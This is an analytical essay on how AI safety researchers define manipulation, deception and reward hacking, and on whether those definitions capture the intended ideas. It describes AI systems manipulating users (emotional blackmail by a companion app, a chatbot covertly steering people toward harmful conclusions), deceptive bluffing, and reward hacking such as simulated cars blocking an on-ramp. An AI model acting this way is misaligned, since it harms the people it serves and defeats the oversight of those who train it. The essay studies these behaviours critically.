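Carroll, Chan and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that when people know about an influence, the system is persuading them if they agree to it and coercing them if they don't. But a person can be unaware of many things, including how a system makes its choices, how developers trained it, or even that it exists, and it is unclear which of these a person must be unaware of for the influence to count as covert.

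Whether manipulation is harmful depends on people's values. Making consent the default on organ donor forms can greatly increase the number of donors, mostly because people don't bother to change it. Some people would call this beneficial manipulation, while others would say that bypassing people's judgement is harmful even for a good cause. Some researchers avoid the question by calling all intentional influence manipulative, but that definition would include a good tutor's influence.

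The paper doesn't settle on a single definition. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, quote one that uses the first three elements. Under this definition, a system is manipulative if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change someone "intentionally and covertly". The words "as if" let an observer judge intent from behaviour without claiming that the system has a mind.

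Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, leave out intent altogether. They call a system's message manipulative if the person responds to it in a way that benefits the system, and does so for at least one of three reasons:

- The message bypassed the person's rational deliberation.
- It gave them a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or a misplaced fear.
- It put them under pressure, by imposing a cost if they refused.

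They need all three because each covers cases the others miss. Philosophers who treat manipulation as trickery have trouble explaining why peer pressure counts, and those who treat it as pressure have the same trouble with tricks.

"Benefits the system" can mean that the response earns more reward under the objective developers used in training. Kenton and colleagues include this condition to separate manipulation from mistakes. Developers can change which responses benefit a system, but they may never be able to remove every mistake.

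Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out a weakness in defining manipulation by the training objective alone. Many language models first learn to imitate human writing, including novels in which characters manipulate each other. A model might copy a guilt trip from such a novel without getting any reward for the reader's reaction. Under that definition, the guilt trip would be a mistake rather than manipulation, but the person who gives in to it would hardly notice the difference.

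### Charm, emotional blackmail and a health warning

We can compare the definitions on three cases. The first two involve a companion app that earns reward when a user renews his subscription. In the first, the app charms him with warm praise whenever he thinks of cancelling. In the second, it uses emotional blackmail, telling him it will never speak to him again if he cancels. In the third, another app earns reward when users give up smoking, and it shows them accurate but horrifying photographs of diseased lungs.

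| Case | Incentive, intent and covertness | Kenton and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|
| Charm | Manipulation if he doesn't see what the praise is for | Manipulation if the praise bypasses his deliberation |
| Emotional blackmail | Not manipulation, because he can see what the app is doing | Manipulation, because the app puts him under pressure |
| Truthful health warning | Not manipulation if the purpose is clear | Manipulation if the photographs bypass deliberation |

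Requiring harm in the first definition would make it narrower still. Charming a user into renewing would then count as manipulation only if he would be better off cancelling.

Emotional blackmail is the hardest case for the definition that requires covertness. Franklin and colleagues object that people can know they are being manipulated, and give guilt trips as the classic example. Classing such open pressure as coercion instead doesn't fit the definition of coercion that Carroll, Chan and colleagues quote, which is leaving somebody with only one acceptable option. An app that makes a user feel guilty about cancelling doesn't coerce him in that sense, because he can still cancel, and it doesn't persuade him with reasons either. A definition of manipulation that leaves this case out excludes behaviour that most people would want a word like "manipulative" to cover.

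Kenton and colleagues' definition has the opposite problem. They admit that it may include the health warning, as well as moving stories, jokes that briefly mislead the listener, and films with surprise endings, but they accept this because they would rather know about such behaviour even when it benefits people. That is reasonable for a monitoring tool, since somebody can review each case and dismiss the harmless ones. It would work badly as a legal ban, because it would prohibit effective health campaigns along with emotional blackmail.

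The benefit condition also excludes side effects, as the instrumental control incentive does. If developers rewarded the health app for something unrelated to smoking, the same photographs could affect the same person in the same way without counting as manipulation.

### Deception

Carroll, Chan and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Definitions of deception vary, but most require the deceiver to intend to make somebody believe something the deceiver thinks is false. The deceiver doesn't have to say anything untrue. For example, to keep a friend off a plane, you could make them overestimate the danger by telling them about real recent crashes.

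Kenton and colleagues again leave out intent, adapting a definition of deception that biologists use for animal signals. A system deceives a person if the person responds to its signal in a way that benefits the system and would be appropriate if some claim were true, but the claim is false. They add that withholding a signal can also be deceptive, since people expect an AI assistant to cooperate with them. Under this definition, the office assistant deceived the manager by keeping quiet about the later subscription charges, even though it got full marks for truth.

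Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, white lies count as deception if the system gains from them, whether or not they harm the person. Franklin and colleagues want a definition suitable for a law. Theirs requires that the system aim to distort someone's understanding, preferences or behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm, so it would exclude most white lies.

Other researchers have tried to define intent precisely enough to test for it. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses definitions from earlier work on causal games, which are causal graphs with more than one agent. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if it would be willing to switch policies once that outcome was guaranteed anyway.

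The paper's example is a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender knows whether it is strong or weak, and it is usually strong. It can defend or retreat, and the attacker sees only this choice. Suppose, for illustration, that the defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The attacker attacks only if the defender retreats.

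| What a weak defender does | Attacker responds normally | Attacker never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Defends (a bluff) | 2 | 2 |
| Retreats (honest) | 1 | 3 |

A weak defender normally does better by bluffing, but if the attacker were never going to attack, the defender would do better by being honest. The defender therefore bluffs to prevent the attack, so under the definition it intends to prevent the attack. To show that the bluff is deceptive, we would also need to show that the defender intends the attacker to hold a false belief about the defender's strength.

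This test considers only the defender's behaviour, not what it feels or says about its motives. Applying the test requires knowing what the defender would do in a world where nobody attacks. We can calculate that in a small game. For a language model talking to a person, somebody has to construct a realistic conversation in which the desired outcome is already certain, and the result may depend on how they construct it.

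The test also classifies the three cases differently. The companion app intends its user to renew, whether it uses charm or emotional blackmail. If the praise is sincere and the threat is real, the user may not believe anything false, in which case the app hasn't deceived him. A monitor that looks only for deception could therefore miss both tactics.

### Comparing the measures with people's judgements

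*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compares several measures of deception with human judgements of how deceptive 60 dialogues were. The dialogues included 15 from each of four tasks, one of which was negotiation. Some measures counted false statements or deceptive acts. Another, belief misalignment, measured how far the listener's beliefs ended up from the truth, and it matched the human judgements most closely in all four tasks.

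These measures can disagree. Suppose one person selling a flat tells three small lies that the buyer ignores, while another makes a single remark that convinces the buyer that a damp flat is dry. The first seller makes more false statements, but the second changes the buyer's beliefs more. The result suggests that people give a lot of weight to how far somebody has been misled, though 60 dialogues is a small sample.

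Belief misalignment comes closer than most of the definitions to measuring an effect on a person. But it doesn't include intent, so an honest mistake could score as badly as a lie. To measure it, researchers also have to know both the truth and what the listener believes, which is much easier in an artificial negotiation than in a conversation about somebody's marriage. And if the user of the companion app renews because of a real threat, his beliefs are accurate, so the measure doesn't detect the blackmail.

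Manipulation seems harder for people to recognise consistently. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that warns people when a chatbot uses manipulative tactics such as flattery or false scarcity. They first considered detecting the tactics automatically. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies, and a language model labelled the same replies. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa ranged from 0.35 to 0.49 between the two researchers, and from 0.01 to 0.11 between the language model and the researchers.

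If two people each called half of the replies manipulative, they would agree on 50% by chance. A kappa of 0.4 would mean they agreed on 70%, and a kappa of 0.05 would mean they agreed on 52.5%, so the language model's labels were hardly better than guesses. Smith and colleagues gave up on automatic detection. They had the chatbot choose a tactic before writing each reply, and the interface showed that choice. This works in an experiment, but a company or regulator checking somebody else's chatbot wouldn't have this information.

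In the main experiment, 488 people asked the chatbot for advice while it secretly pushed them towards a harmful conclusion. They rated how true a related statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. People who saw the warnings moved 78% less towards the chatbot's conclusion than people who didn't. This fits the idea that manipulation depends on being covert. But the warnings also explained how each tactic worked and what the chatbot might be trying to achieve, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing about the influence from the effect of getting good advice on how to resist it.

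People who saw the warnings still moved about a fifth as far as the others, on average. Some of that movement may have happened before the first warning, which appeared only after the chatbot's third reply. If any of it happened afterwards, the chatbot was influencing people who already knew it might be manipulating them, and a definition that requires covertness might not count that as manipulation.

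## How to test whether a property delivers its intended effect

Most of the gaps between names and effects described so far came to light because somebody happened to think of the right example. A more systematic check could go through eight steps, starting with those that need only pen and paper:

1. Write down the intended effect before reading the definition.
2. Replace the name with a neutral symbol and see what still follows.
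3. Look for a system that has the property but lacks the effect.
4. Look for a system that has the effect but lacks the property.
5. Check that something useful can meet the definition at all.
6. List the assumptions and break them one by one.
7. Put a strong optimiser against the property in simulation.
8. Compare the property with people's judgements.

### Checks on paper

A definition quickly changes what its readers think the word means, so it helps to write down the expected effect before reading the definition, as a claim that could turn out to be false. "The agent won't drug its teacher to raise its score" is specific enough to check, while "the agent is safe" is too vague. People may expect different effects, so it is worth asking several, including whoever will decide how closely to monitor the system.

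One test is to replace the property's name with a neutral symbol such as G0034, which is McDermott's old remedy for wishful names. If part of the expected effect no longer seems obvious, we inferred that part from the original name, and it needs a separate argument. The test can't show that the effect is absent, because a system may be safe for reasons the definition leaves out.

In the case of Holtman's smiling teacher, the property holds but the intended effect doesn't occur. The same is true of the person behind the relabelled doors, who keeps 2 bits of empowerment but can't choose a room. One such case refutes the claim that every system with the property has the effect, but it doesn't show how common such systems are. If nobody finds a case, there may still be one that the searchers didn't think of.

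Searching for systems that have the intended effect but lack the property reveals properties that are too strict or that track something else. For example, the recommender that does best by leaving its user's views moderate still has an instrumental control incentive, so a designer who insisted on having none would reject it. A property that raises false alarms can still be useful, unless it raises so many that people stop checking for it.

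A definition can also be so strict that only a useless system meets it, and theorems about it may then be correct but unhelpful. Some of the notions of alignment that Carroll and colleagues compared had this problem, since in many settings they left the system nothing to do. Even proving that a useful system that meets the definition exists doesn't show how to build one.

### What the Wi-Fi proofs left out

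Breaking a proof's assumptions one at a time, while leaving the others in place, shows which ones the intended effect depends on. WPA2, a widely used security protocol for Wi-Fi, is an example of how much can depend on an assumption that nobody checks.

When a laptop joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a fresh encryption key. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gives a formal proof of correctness for this "handshake". The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that the handshake produces a secret, strong key even if an attacker tampers with the messages. Other proofs showed that the encryption itself is highly secure, as long as certain numbers used with the key never repeat.

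In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens showed that an attacker could still break the protection, because a device could install the same key twice and the second installation restarted the numbers. The handshake proof covered agreeing on a key but not installing it repeatedly. The encryption proofs assumed that the numbers never repeat, which the handshake proof didn't guarantee.

*Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, by Galois, a company that specialises in formal proofs, points out that the discovery of KRACK didn't invalidate the protocol's earlier security proofs, because they never covered the behaviour in question. Galois blames the way researchers present their results. They know exactly what they have proved but worry that it will sound dull, so they write "we have proved this protocol secure". Readers then stop looking for problems in behaviour the proof didn't cover.

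*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) presents the first model detailed enough to show the problem. It proves, using about 70 intermediate results, that the repaired design keeps its keys secret. For a device's main key, the hardest part of the proof was showing that the numbers never repeat, which earlier attempts to verify WPA2 had neglected completely.

The paper also lists six assumptions of its own model, including that messages leave a queue in the order they joined it. A tester can check each item on such a list against real devices. But the check covers only the assumptions somebody thought to list, and in 2005 nobody had listed repeated installation.

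### Optimisers and people

People who look for counterexamples tend to think of failures they already know about, whereas an optimiser may find a way to score that nobody considered. The simulation has to measure the intended effect separately from whatever the agent maximises, using a standard that doesn't come from the property itself. Armstrong and colleagues' grid experiments did not meet this requirement because they took the mother's answer as correct. If the optimiser finds no loophole, it may have been too weak, or the simulation may have left out the part of the world that contains one.

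Simulated people are also a poor substitute for real ones, so the last step is to ask whether the property matches what people mean by its name. Social scientists have a well-developed way to do this. They often have to infer things they can't observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, from things they can, such as income. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call the unobserved thing the "construct" and the way of measuring it the "operationalization". A measurement has construct validity to the extent that it captures the construct and is useful for its purpose.

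One example is software that American health systems use to pick patients for extra care. The construct was how much care a patient needs, and the software measured it by predicting the cost of their care. But patients with poor access to care have lower costs than equally sick patients with good access. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health.

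Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity. They apply them to measurements, but we can treat "meets the definition" as a measurement with two possible results and ask the same questions of a safety property:

| Aspect | Question about a measurement | Example for a safety property |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Would anyone call a robot "corrigible" if it cuts the cable of its off switch? |
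| Content validity | Does it cover everything relevant, and nothing else? | Does the definition of "uninfluenceable" include the teacher? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures that researchers have already validated? | Do a measure of deception and careful human judges pick out the same dialogues? |
| Discriminant validity | Is it partly measuring something else? | Do systems count as "non-manipulative" only because they say very little? |
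| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that it doesn't include? | Do people regret fewer decisions after using systems with the property? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what we have good reason to believe about the construct? | Does measured manipulation rise when a system gains from it? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Do operators stop watching a system because of its label? |

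The answers don't give a simple pass or fail. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is always a matter of degree and needs critical reasoning to support it.

Agreement between two measures proves little if both have the same flaw. Courts in the United States use scores that are supposed to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, but at least one such system counts arrests instead of crimes. Its scores would probably agree quite well with any others based on arrests.

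Human judgements can serve as a standard only if they are reliable. Jacobs and Wallach mention an experienced teacher whose official effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, an implausible change for any teacher. Judgements of manipulation can also be unreliable, since the two researchers who labelled chatbot replies for Smith and colleagues agreed only moderately. Good manipulation is also hard to notice, so human judges may miss it.

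When a language model acts as the judge, its scores need validating like any others. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to such judges. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), people who evaluate AI systems have given construct validity little attention.

### Testing "unhackable"

Designers usually have to train a system on a proxy, a reward function that only approximates the true one. Reward hacking occurs when the system scores well on the proxy but badly on the true reward. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing the race.

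Someone who hears that a proxy is "unhackable" will probably expect that training on it can't end this way, so we write that down as the intended effect before the definition.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total rewards of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

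J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Otherwise it is unhackable. In other words, no change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other.

The definition compares every pair of policies because nobody can predict which ones training will pass through. In a popular simulation of a running robot, for example, a better optimiser found cartwheeling, which scored so much higher than earlier methods that it broke the simulator.

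The main example is a household robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. Its owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. Suppose the robot's proxy reward gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic then earns more proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, 1 point to 0, but is worth less to the owner, 1 point to 2. Because the two reward functions rank these plans in opposite orders, the pair is hackable. If the proxy also gives a point for the bedroom, no two of the eight possible plans are ranked in opposite orders, so the pair is unhackable.

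One test is to replace the property's name with a neutral symbol. If we call an unhackable pair of reward functions K, then "this pair is not K" means that the two functions rank at least two policies in opposite orders. This doesn't establish whether training would ever move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues write that learned reward functions are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". With "not K" in place of "hackable", the conclusion clearly needs another argument, and the original name is misleading because it is too alarming. They seem aware of the gap, since they also write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

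One test is to look for a case that has the property but not the intended effect. For example, a proxy that gives 0 points for everything is unhackable whatever the true reward is, because it never ranks one policy above another. A robot trained on it could flood the kitchen without lowering its score.

A robot can do what its owner wants even when its proxy reward is hackable. Suppose the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 3, and the robot earns 1 point for each room it cleans. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen under the proxy (2 to 1) but lower under the true reward (2.5 to 3), so the pair of rewards is hackable. Yet a robot that maximises this proxy cleans all three rooms, as the owner wants. The disagreement matters only if something prevents the robot from cleaning all three, such as a battery that lasts for either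 the kitchen or the other two rooms.

The definition also treats the two reward functions alike, although we mostly worry about policies that score high on the proxy. A dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable if the robot could stop climate change by neglecting the dishes, because the proxy would rank that policy too low. Skalse and colleagues admit that a robot is very unlikely to find this policy while learning to wash dishes, and they call their definition "arguably too strict".

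**Can anything useful qualify?** The pair in the cleaning example is no longer unhackable if the robot may act at random. With the proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom, a robot that always cleans just the attic gets 1 point from the proxy and 1 from the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine days out of ten, averages 0.9 from the proxy and 1.9 from the owner. The second robot is better for the owner but scores lower on the proxy.

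Skalse and colleagues prove that almost all pairs of reward functions are hackable. If we allow all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a pair is unhackable only if one function gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically.

The argument is easiest for policies that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. Suppose a true reward and a proxy form an unhackable pair, and neither is constant. Then some policy is best by both functions and another is worst by both. Scale each function so that the best policy scores 100% and the worst scores 0%. By tossing a weighted coin to choose between these two policies, the agent can get any score in between, and the score is the same on both scales. Now suppose some other policy scores 40% on the true reward and 60% on the proxy. Choosing with a fair coin scores 50% on both, which is better than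 that policy on the true reward but worse on the proxy, so the pair would be hackable. If the pair is unhackable, every policy must therefore have the same score on both scales, so the two functions rank all policies identically.

This trick doesn't work for policies without a memory, but the theorem still holds for them. The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. The theorem also holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that choose one action 99% of the time.

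The definition fails this test badly, because a robot learns nothing from a constant proxy, and a designer who already had a function that ranked every policy correctly wouldn't need a proxy.

Unhackability is less restrictive for a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a finite environment. If at least two of the policies behave differently, every reward function has an unhackable partner that isn't constant and ranks the policies differently from the original. Skalse and colleagues find one by gradually changing the original reward function into another that reverses its ranking of two policies. Policies must tie before they can swap places, so the reward function at the first tie has not reversed any ranking and can serve as the partner.

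That can leave very little room for error. In a small environment with two states, two actions and four such policies, the proxy could rank two policies as equal but had to rank everything else correctly. Only certain pairs could be tied. Many AI systems also act partly at random. Language models, for example, usually pick each word by chance from a list of likely ones.

One test is to change the environment or the true reward, which the definition assumes are fixed. If the robot earns points for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, and the owner starts cooking more and comes to value a clean kitchen at 2, the proxy and the true reward become a hackable pair, even for a robot that never acts at random. This is because the proxy gives a higher score for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning only the kitchen, while the owner prefers the kitchen.

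Skalse and colleagues trained no agents, but they describe earlier experiments in which Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. Nearly any such proxy counts as hackable under the strict definition, so the label could hardly have predicted which five settings would show reward hacking, which is a failure of predictive validity. Skalse and colleagues also don't compare the label with people's judgements.

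### A definition with a point of comparison

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) replaces this definition with one that depends on a reference policy, called the base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving, such as normal human driving.

They want a definition of hacking to exclude functions that nobody would have chosen as a proxy. For example, training a system on the exact opposite of what you want will produce a terrible result, but that isn't hacking. They also want the definition to set a threshold for how bad a result must be, since a mediocre result doesn't always mean the system has exploited a flaw.

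The base policy serves both purposes. A reward function counts as a proxy if its scores are positively correlated with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. The proxy R̃ is hackable if some policy π that is optimal for R̃ earns less true reward R than the base policy:

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

Laidlaw and colleagues don't apply this to the cleaning robot, but the calculation is short. Suppose the base policy tosses a fair coin for each room to decide whether to clean it. The numbers in the first two columns are the points for the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and the "old verdict" is for a robot that doesn't act at random:

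| Proxy | True reward | Old verdict | Correlation | True score of base policy | Lowest true score of a policy optimal for the proxy | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | Unhackable | 0.82 | 1.5 | 2 | Not hackable |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | Hackable | 0.58 | 1.5 | 1 | Hackable |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1.5, 3 | Hackable | 0.91 | 2.75 | 5.5 | Not hackable |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | Unhackable | None | 1.5 | 0 | Not a proxy |

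The new definition passes the test that the old one failed most clearly, because it gives the more natural answer in both cases where the old one went wrong. It no longer flags the robot that cleans the whole house (third row), and it excludes the proxy that rewards nothing (last row). A useful but imperfect proxy can qualify (first row), even if the robot may act at random.

Whether a proxy counts as hackable under this definition depends heavily on the base policy. If the base policy cleans each room nine times out of ten, its true score rises from 1.5 to 2.7. The proxy in the first row can still produce a robot that scores 2, which is now lower than the base policy's score, so the proxy counts as hackable even though neither it nor the owner's wishes have changed.

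A poor base policy causes the opposite problem, where the definition misses reward hacking. In one of the paper's tests, a robot waters tomatoes, and its proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. Suppose the robot spent half its time in the sprinkler but still watered slightly more than a base policy that does little watering. Most people would probably say the robot was exploiting the flaw in its reward, but this would not count as reward hacking under the definition.

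### What the experiments measured

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five simulated settings. In one, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is based on total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, commuting time falls as average speed rises. When the researchers trained the cars on speed alone, the cars blocked an on-ramp, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while everyone on the ramp stood still.

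The researchers also trained policies with a penalty for departing from the base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better and each row has its own scale. The fourth column shows the most successful of the penalties they tried:

| Setting | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the proxy with a penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
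| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot replies | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all five settings, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and training on the proxy alone pushed the true reward well below the base policy's. The definition therefore passes the optimiser test, in that it covers the reward hacking an optimiser produces. But most of these settings came from earlier research on reward hacking, so they can't show how often the definition would give false positives outside known cases.

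The phrase "close to the base policy" also has more than one formal meaning. Developers who train chatbots from human feedback usually penalise differences from the base policy in the actions a policy chooses. Laidlaw and colleagues also penalised differences in how often it reaches each situation. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time is close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's blood sugar goes far outside the healthy range. In the insulin setting, policies trained with penalties based on actions did no better than the base policy, while those trained with penalties based on situations did much better.

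The theory behind the second kind of penalty is a lower bound on the gain in true reward. Let r be the correlation between the two rewards, and measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

χ² measures how far the policy's situations and actions differ from the base policy's. The bound applies only if everything the policy does is something the base policy sometimes does. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement.

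The part in square brackets is 0 for the base policy, so the policy that maximises it scores at least 0. That policy can't earn less true reward than the base policy, which is what Laidlaw and colleagues mean when they say they can "provably avoid" reward hacking. The guarantee is useful, but weaker than the phrase suggests. If the base policy is a recommender that already polarises its users, a new recommender could meet the guarantee while being just as bad.

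To set the penalty correctly, a designer also has to know r, which depends on the true reward. People could estimate r by scoring a sample of the base policy's behaviour, but an error in the estimate would weaken the guarantee. The table avoids this difficulty by reporting the best strength of each penalty, which a designer who can't observe the true reward would have to guess.

Other researchers have found the definition convenient for proofs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts it, calls it less strict than Skalse and colleagues' version, and proves that the paper's repaired rewards aren't hackable in this sense.

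Laidlaw and colleagues decided themselves which cases were intuitively reward hacking, and didn't ask other people to sort examples without seeing the definition. Even in the chatbot setting, the "true" reward came from a larger preference model. They didn't train a chatbot directly on that reward, because they found that it could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

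## Whether a faithful definition is possible

Formal definitions of "uninfluenceable", "corrigible" and "manipulative" have all been found to match the words poorly in some cases. Researchers may not have found the right definitions yet, or some of these words may have no exact meaning. Alignment researchers disagree about which explanation is correct.

### Definitions that hold up under pressure

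In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that some concepts have a "True Name", a mathematical formulation that still works as intended when somebody optimises hard against it.

In one story, planners rewarded a Soviet nail factory for the number of nails it made, and it produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded it for total weight instead, it produced nails like lumps of steel. The story illustrates Goodhart's law, that a proxy stops being a good proxy once people optimise for it.

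Wentworth gives a counterexample from electronics to the common conclusion that every measure will eventually fail in this way. Engineers worry that a device is leaking its internal signals by radio, so they design it so that the leak has zero correlation with those signals. An eavesdropper can still extract information with more complicated statistics. But if the engineers achieve zero mutual information (the quantity behind empowerment), no analysis of the leak can reveal anything about those signals.

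Suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device leaks its square. The correlation between the signal and the leak is zero, because a leak of 1 comes equally often from −1 and 1, which cancel out. Yet an eavesdropper who picks up a 0 knows that the signal is 0. The mutual information is about 0.9 bits, out of the 1.6 bits in the signal.

An exact definition isn't necessarily a faithful one, since zero correlation is as mathematical as zero mutual information. Wentworth's test is to show, by proof and experiment, that whatever meets the definition also has the other properties people expect from the concept. In a comment, he compares this to the search for a definition of force in 1665. The stretch of a spring is one way to measure force, but we trust the modern concept in new situations largely because experiments reliably find that force equals mass times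 acceleration. Uninfluenceability fails Wentworth's test, since the learner in Holtman's example is uninfluenceable and still drugs its teacher.

People sometimes succeed without the right definition. Competitive markets produced good nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets, and the one-time pad, a cipher with a random key as long as the message, seemed obviously secure long before anyone could prove it. Wentworth accepts that alignment researchers might get lucky too. But people also got markets and encryption disastrously wrong, and without a True Name they may not find out until too late. *Agent foundations*, an essay on the same kind of research, cites computation as a case where researchers found a definition that captured what they wanted to engineer.

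One reader objected, in the comments on *Why Agent Foundations?*, that nobody can achieve zero mutual information or even confirm it. If two unrelated fair coins are each tossed three times and both land heads, heads, tails, the mutual information calculated from those tosses is about 0.9 bits. Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is about proxies that fail in new situations, not proxies that are slightly wrong everywhere. Suppose a proxy is never more than 2 points from the true value, and the best option is truly worth 100. That option scores at least 98 on the proxy, so the option with the highest proxy score also scores at least 98 and is truly worth at least 96.

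The arithmetic is right, but it requires the proxy to stay close for every option, including those nobody has thought of. Engineers can get a radio leak close to zero by building a thick enough lead wall, as another reader pointed out, but there is no obvious equivalent for manipulation.

A formula can also fit one concept but not another. Mutual information captures what we mean by a leak extremely well but measures power poorly, as the example of the shuffled doors showed. Wentworth's examples prove that some concepts have faithful definitions, but not that "manipulation" does.

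### Manipulation and free will

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI with motives modelled on the human brain, explains why he doubts that a faithful definition is possible. He fears that an AI that cares about people's pleasure might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. A second motive, respect for people's norms and wishes, may not prevent this, because the AI could gradually change them until people approve. A robust definition of manipulation would help to rule out such changes.

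Byrnes's argument starts with how people ordinarily think about each other. If you watch somebody drink coffee, you can't predict their exact hand movements, but you can predict that they will end up drinking it. Byrnes thinks we explain this by imagining that the person contains a "want", which we treat as having no cause of its own. We then recognise manipulation by tracing causes backwards. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we trace the press past you to Bob's free will and conclude that he manipulated you.

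A person's wants have causes, including hormones, surroundings and conversations. Someone who could trace all of them would find no point where outside influence stops and the person's own will takes over. Byrnes expects AI systems to keep getting better at predicting people, and the distinction between manipulating and informing to make less sense to them as they do.

He adds that people tend to call an interaction "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. We can't settle which it was by asking them afterwards, because successful brainwashing leaves its victims glad it happened.

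Byrnes reviews replacements that other researchers have suggested. One defines an agent as something whose results are easier to predict than its methods. But by that definition, if an AI brainwashes you into wanting paperclips and you devise a brilliant plan to make them, you are still an agent. Another has the AI provide information without caring what people end up wanting. Byrnes thinks this matches our intuitions quite well, but he also thinks nobody can explain something new and difficult without caring whether the listener understands it. Beliefs and desires are closely linked, so an AI that tries to change people's beliefs will also affect their desires.

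People have the same confused idea of manipulation and still manage to help each other, but the confusion may not be harmless in an AI. Byrnes compares the idea to the illusion that the moon follows you at night. A NASA engineer can see this illusion and still plot a course to the moon, but only because the illusion plays no part in the calculation. Similarly, an AI might plan with an accurate model of people in which the idea of manipulation plays no part. Even people who become good at influencing others usually keep doing it and call it inspiration or leadership.

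### Attempts to rescue the idea

Several readers thought Byrnes gave up too early. One defined deception without mentioning free will: A tells H something false or incomplete, H predictably forms a wrong belief and acts on it, and the action serves A's preferences. This definition covers Bob's lie about the button, but not an AI that uses complete and accurate statements to change what H wants. Byrnes replied that he brought in free will mainly to show that a True Name might not exist. We can be sure that socks exist without a mathematical definition of a sock, but he doesn't think we can be as sure about manipulation.

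Max Harms, who works on corrigibility, distinguishes plans from values. An AI that tells you the shop is closed changes your plan to go there, while one that tells you intense stories about the suffering of pigs may change how much you care about pigs. As a stopgap, he proposes penalising the AI for any difference, good or bad, between your values and what they would be if it did nothing. Byrnes had objected that even plain facts can change what people want, but added a note after Harms's reply saying he might have overstated this. Harms regrets that the rule would discourage an AI from discussing the history of philosophy.

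Another reader suggested checking whether the result depends on the listener. If an AI wants everyone to choose pink ponies, it will adapt its arguments until each person does, so we can predict the outcome without knowing who it is talking to. We need to know something about the person to predict where honest advice will lead. Researchers could test this with many different listeners, but a good maths teacher would fail by leading every pupil to the same answer. The reader acknowledged that helpful advice should sometimes make people agree.

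A more elaborate proposal, which one reader attributed to the Alignment Research Center, relies on your possible future selves. For each action the AI could take, we imagine the person you would eventually become, assuming the AI answers your questions honestly. The AI may take an action only if these future selves, taken together, approve. It couldn't show you an irresistible advert for filling the world with paperclips, because nearly all of them would hate the result. But suppose one experience would make you care more about cats than dogs, and nothing would do the opposite. How far the AI may push you then depends on how much weight someone chooses to give the selves who had that experience.

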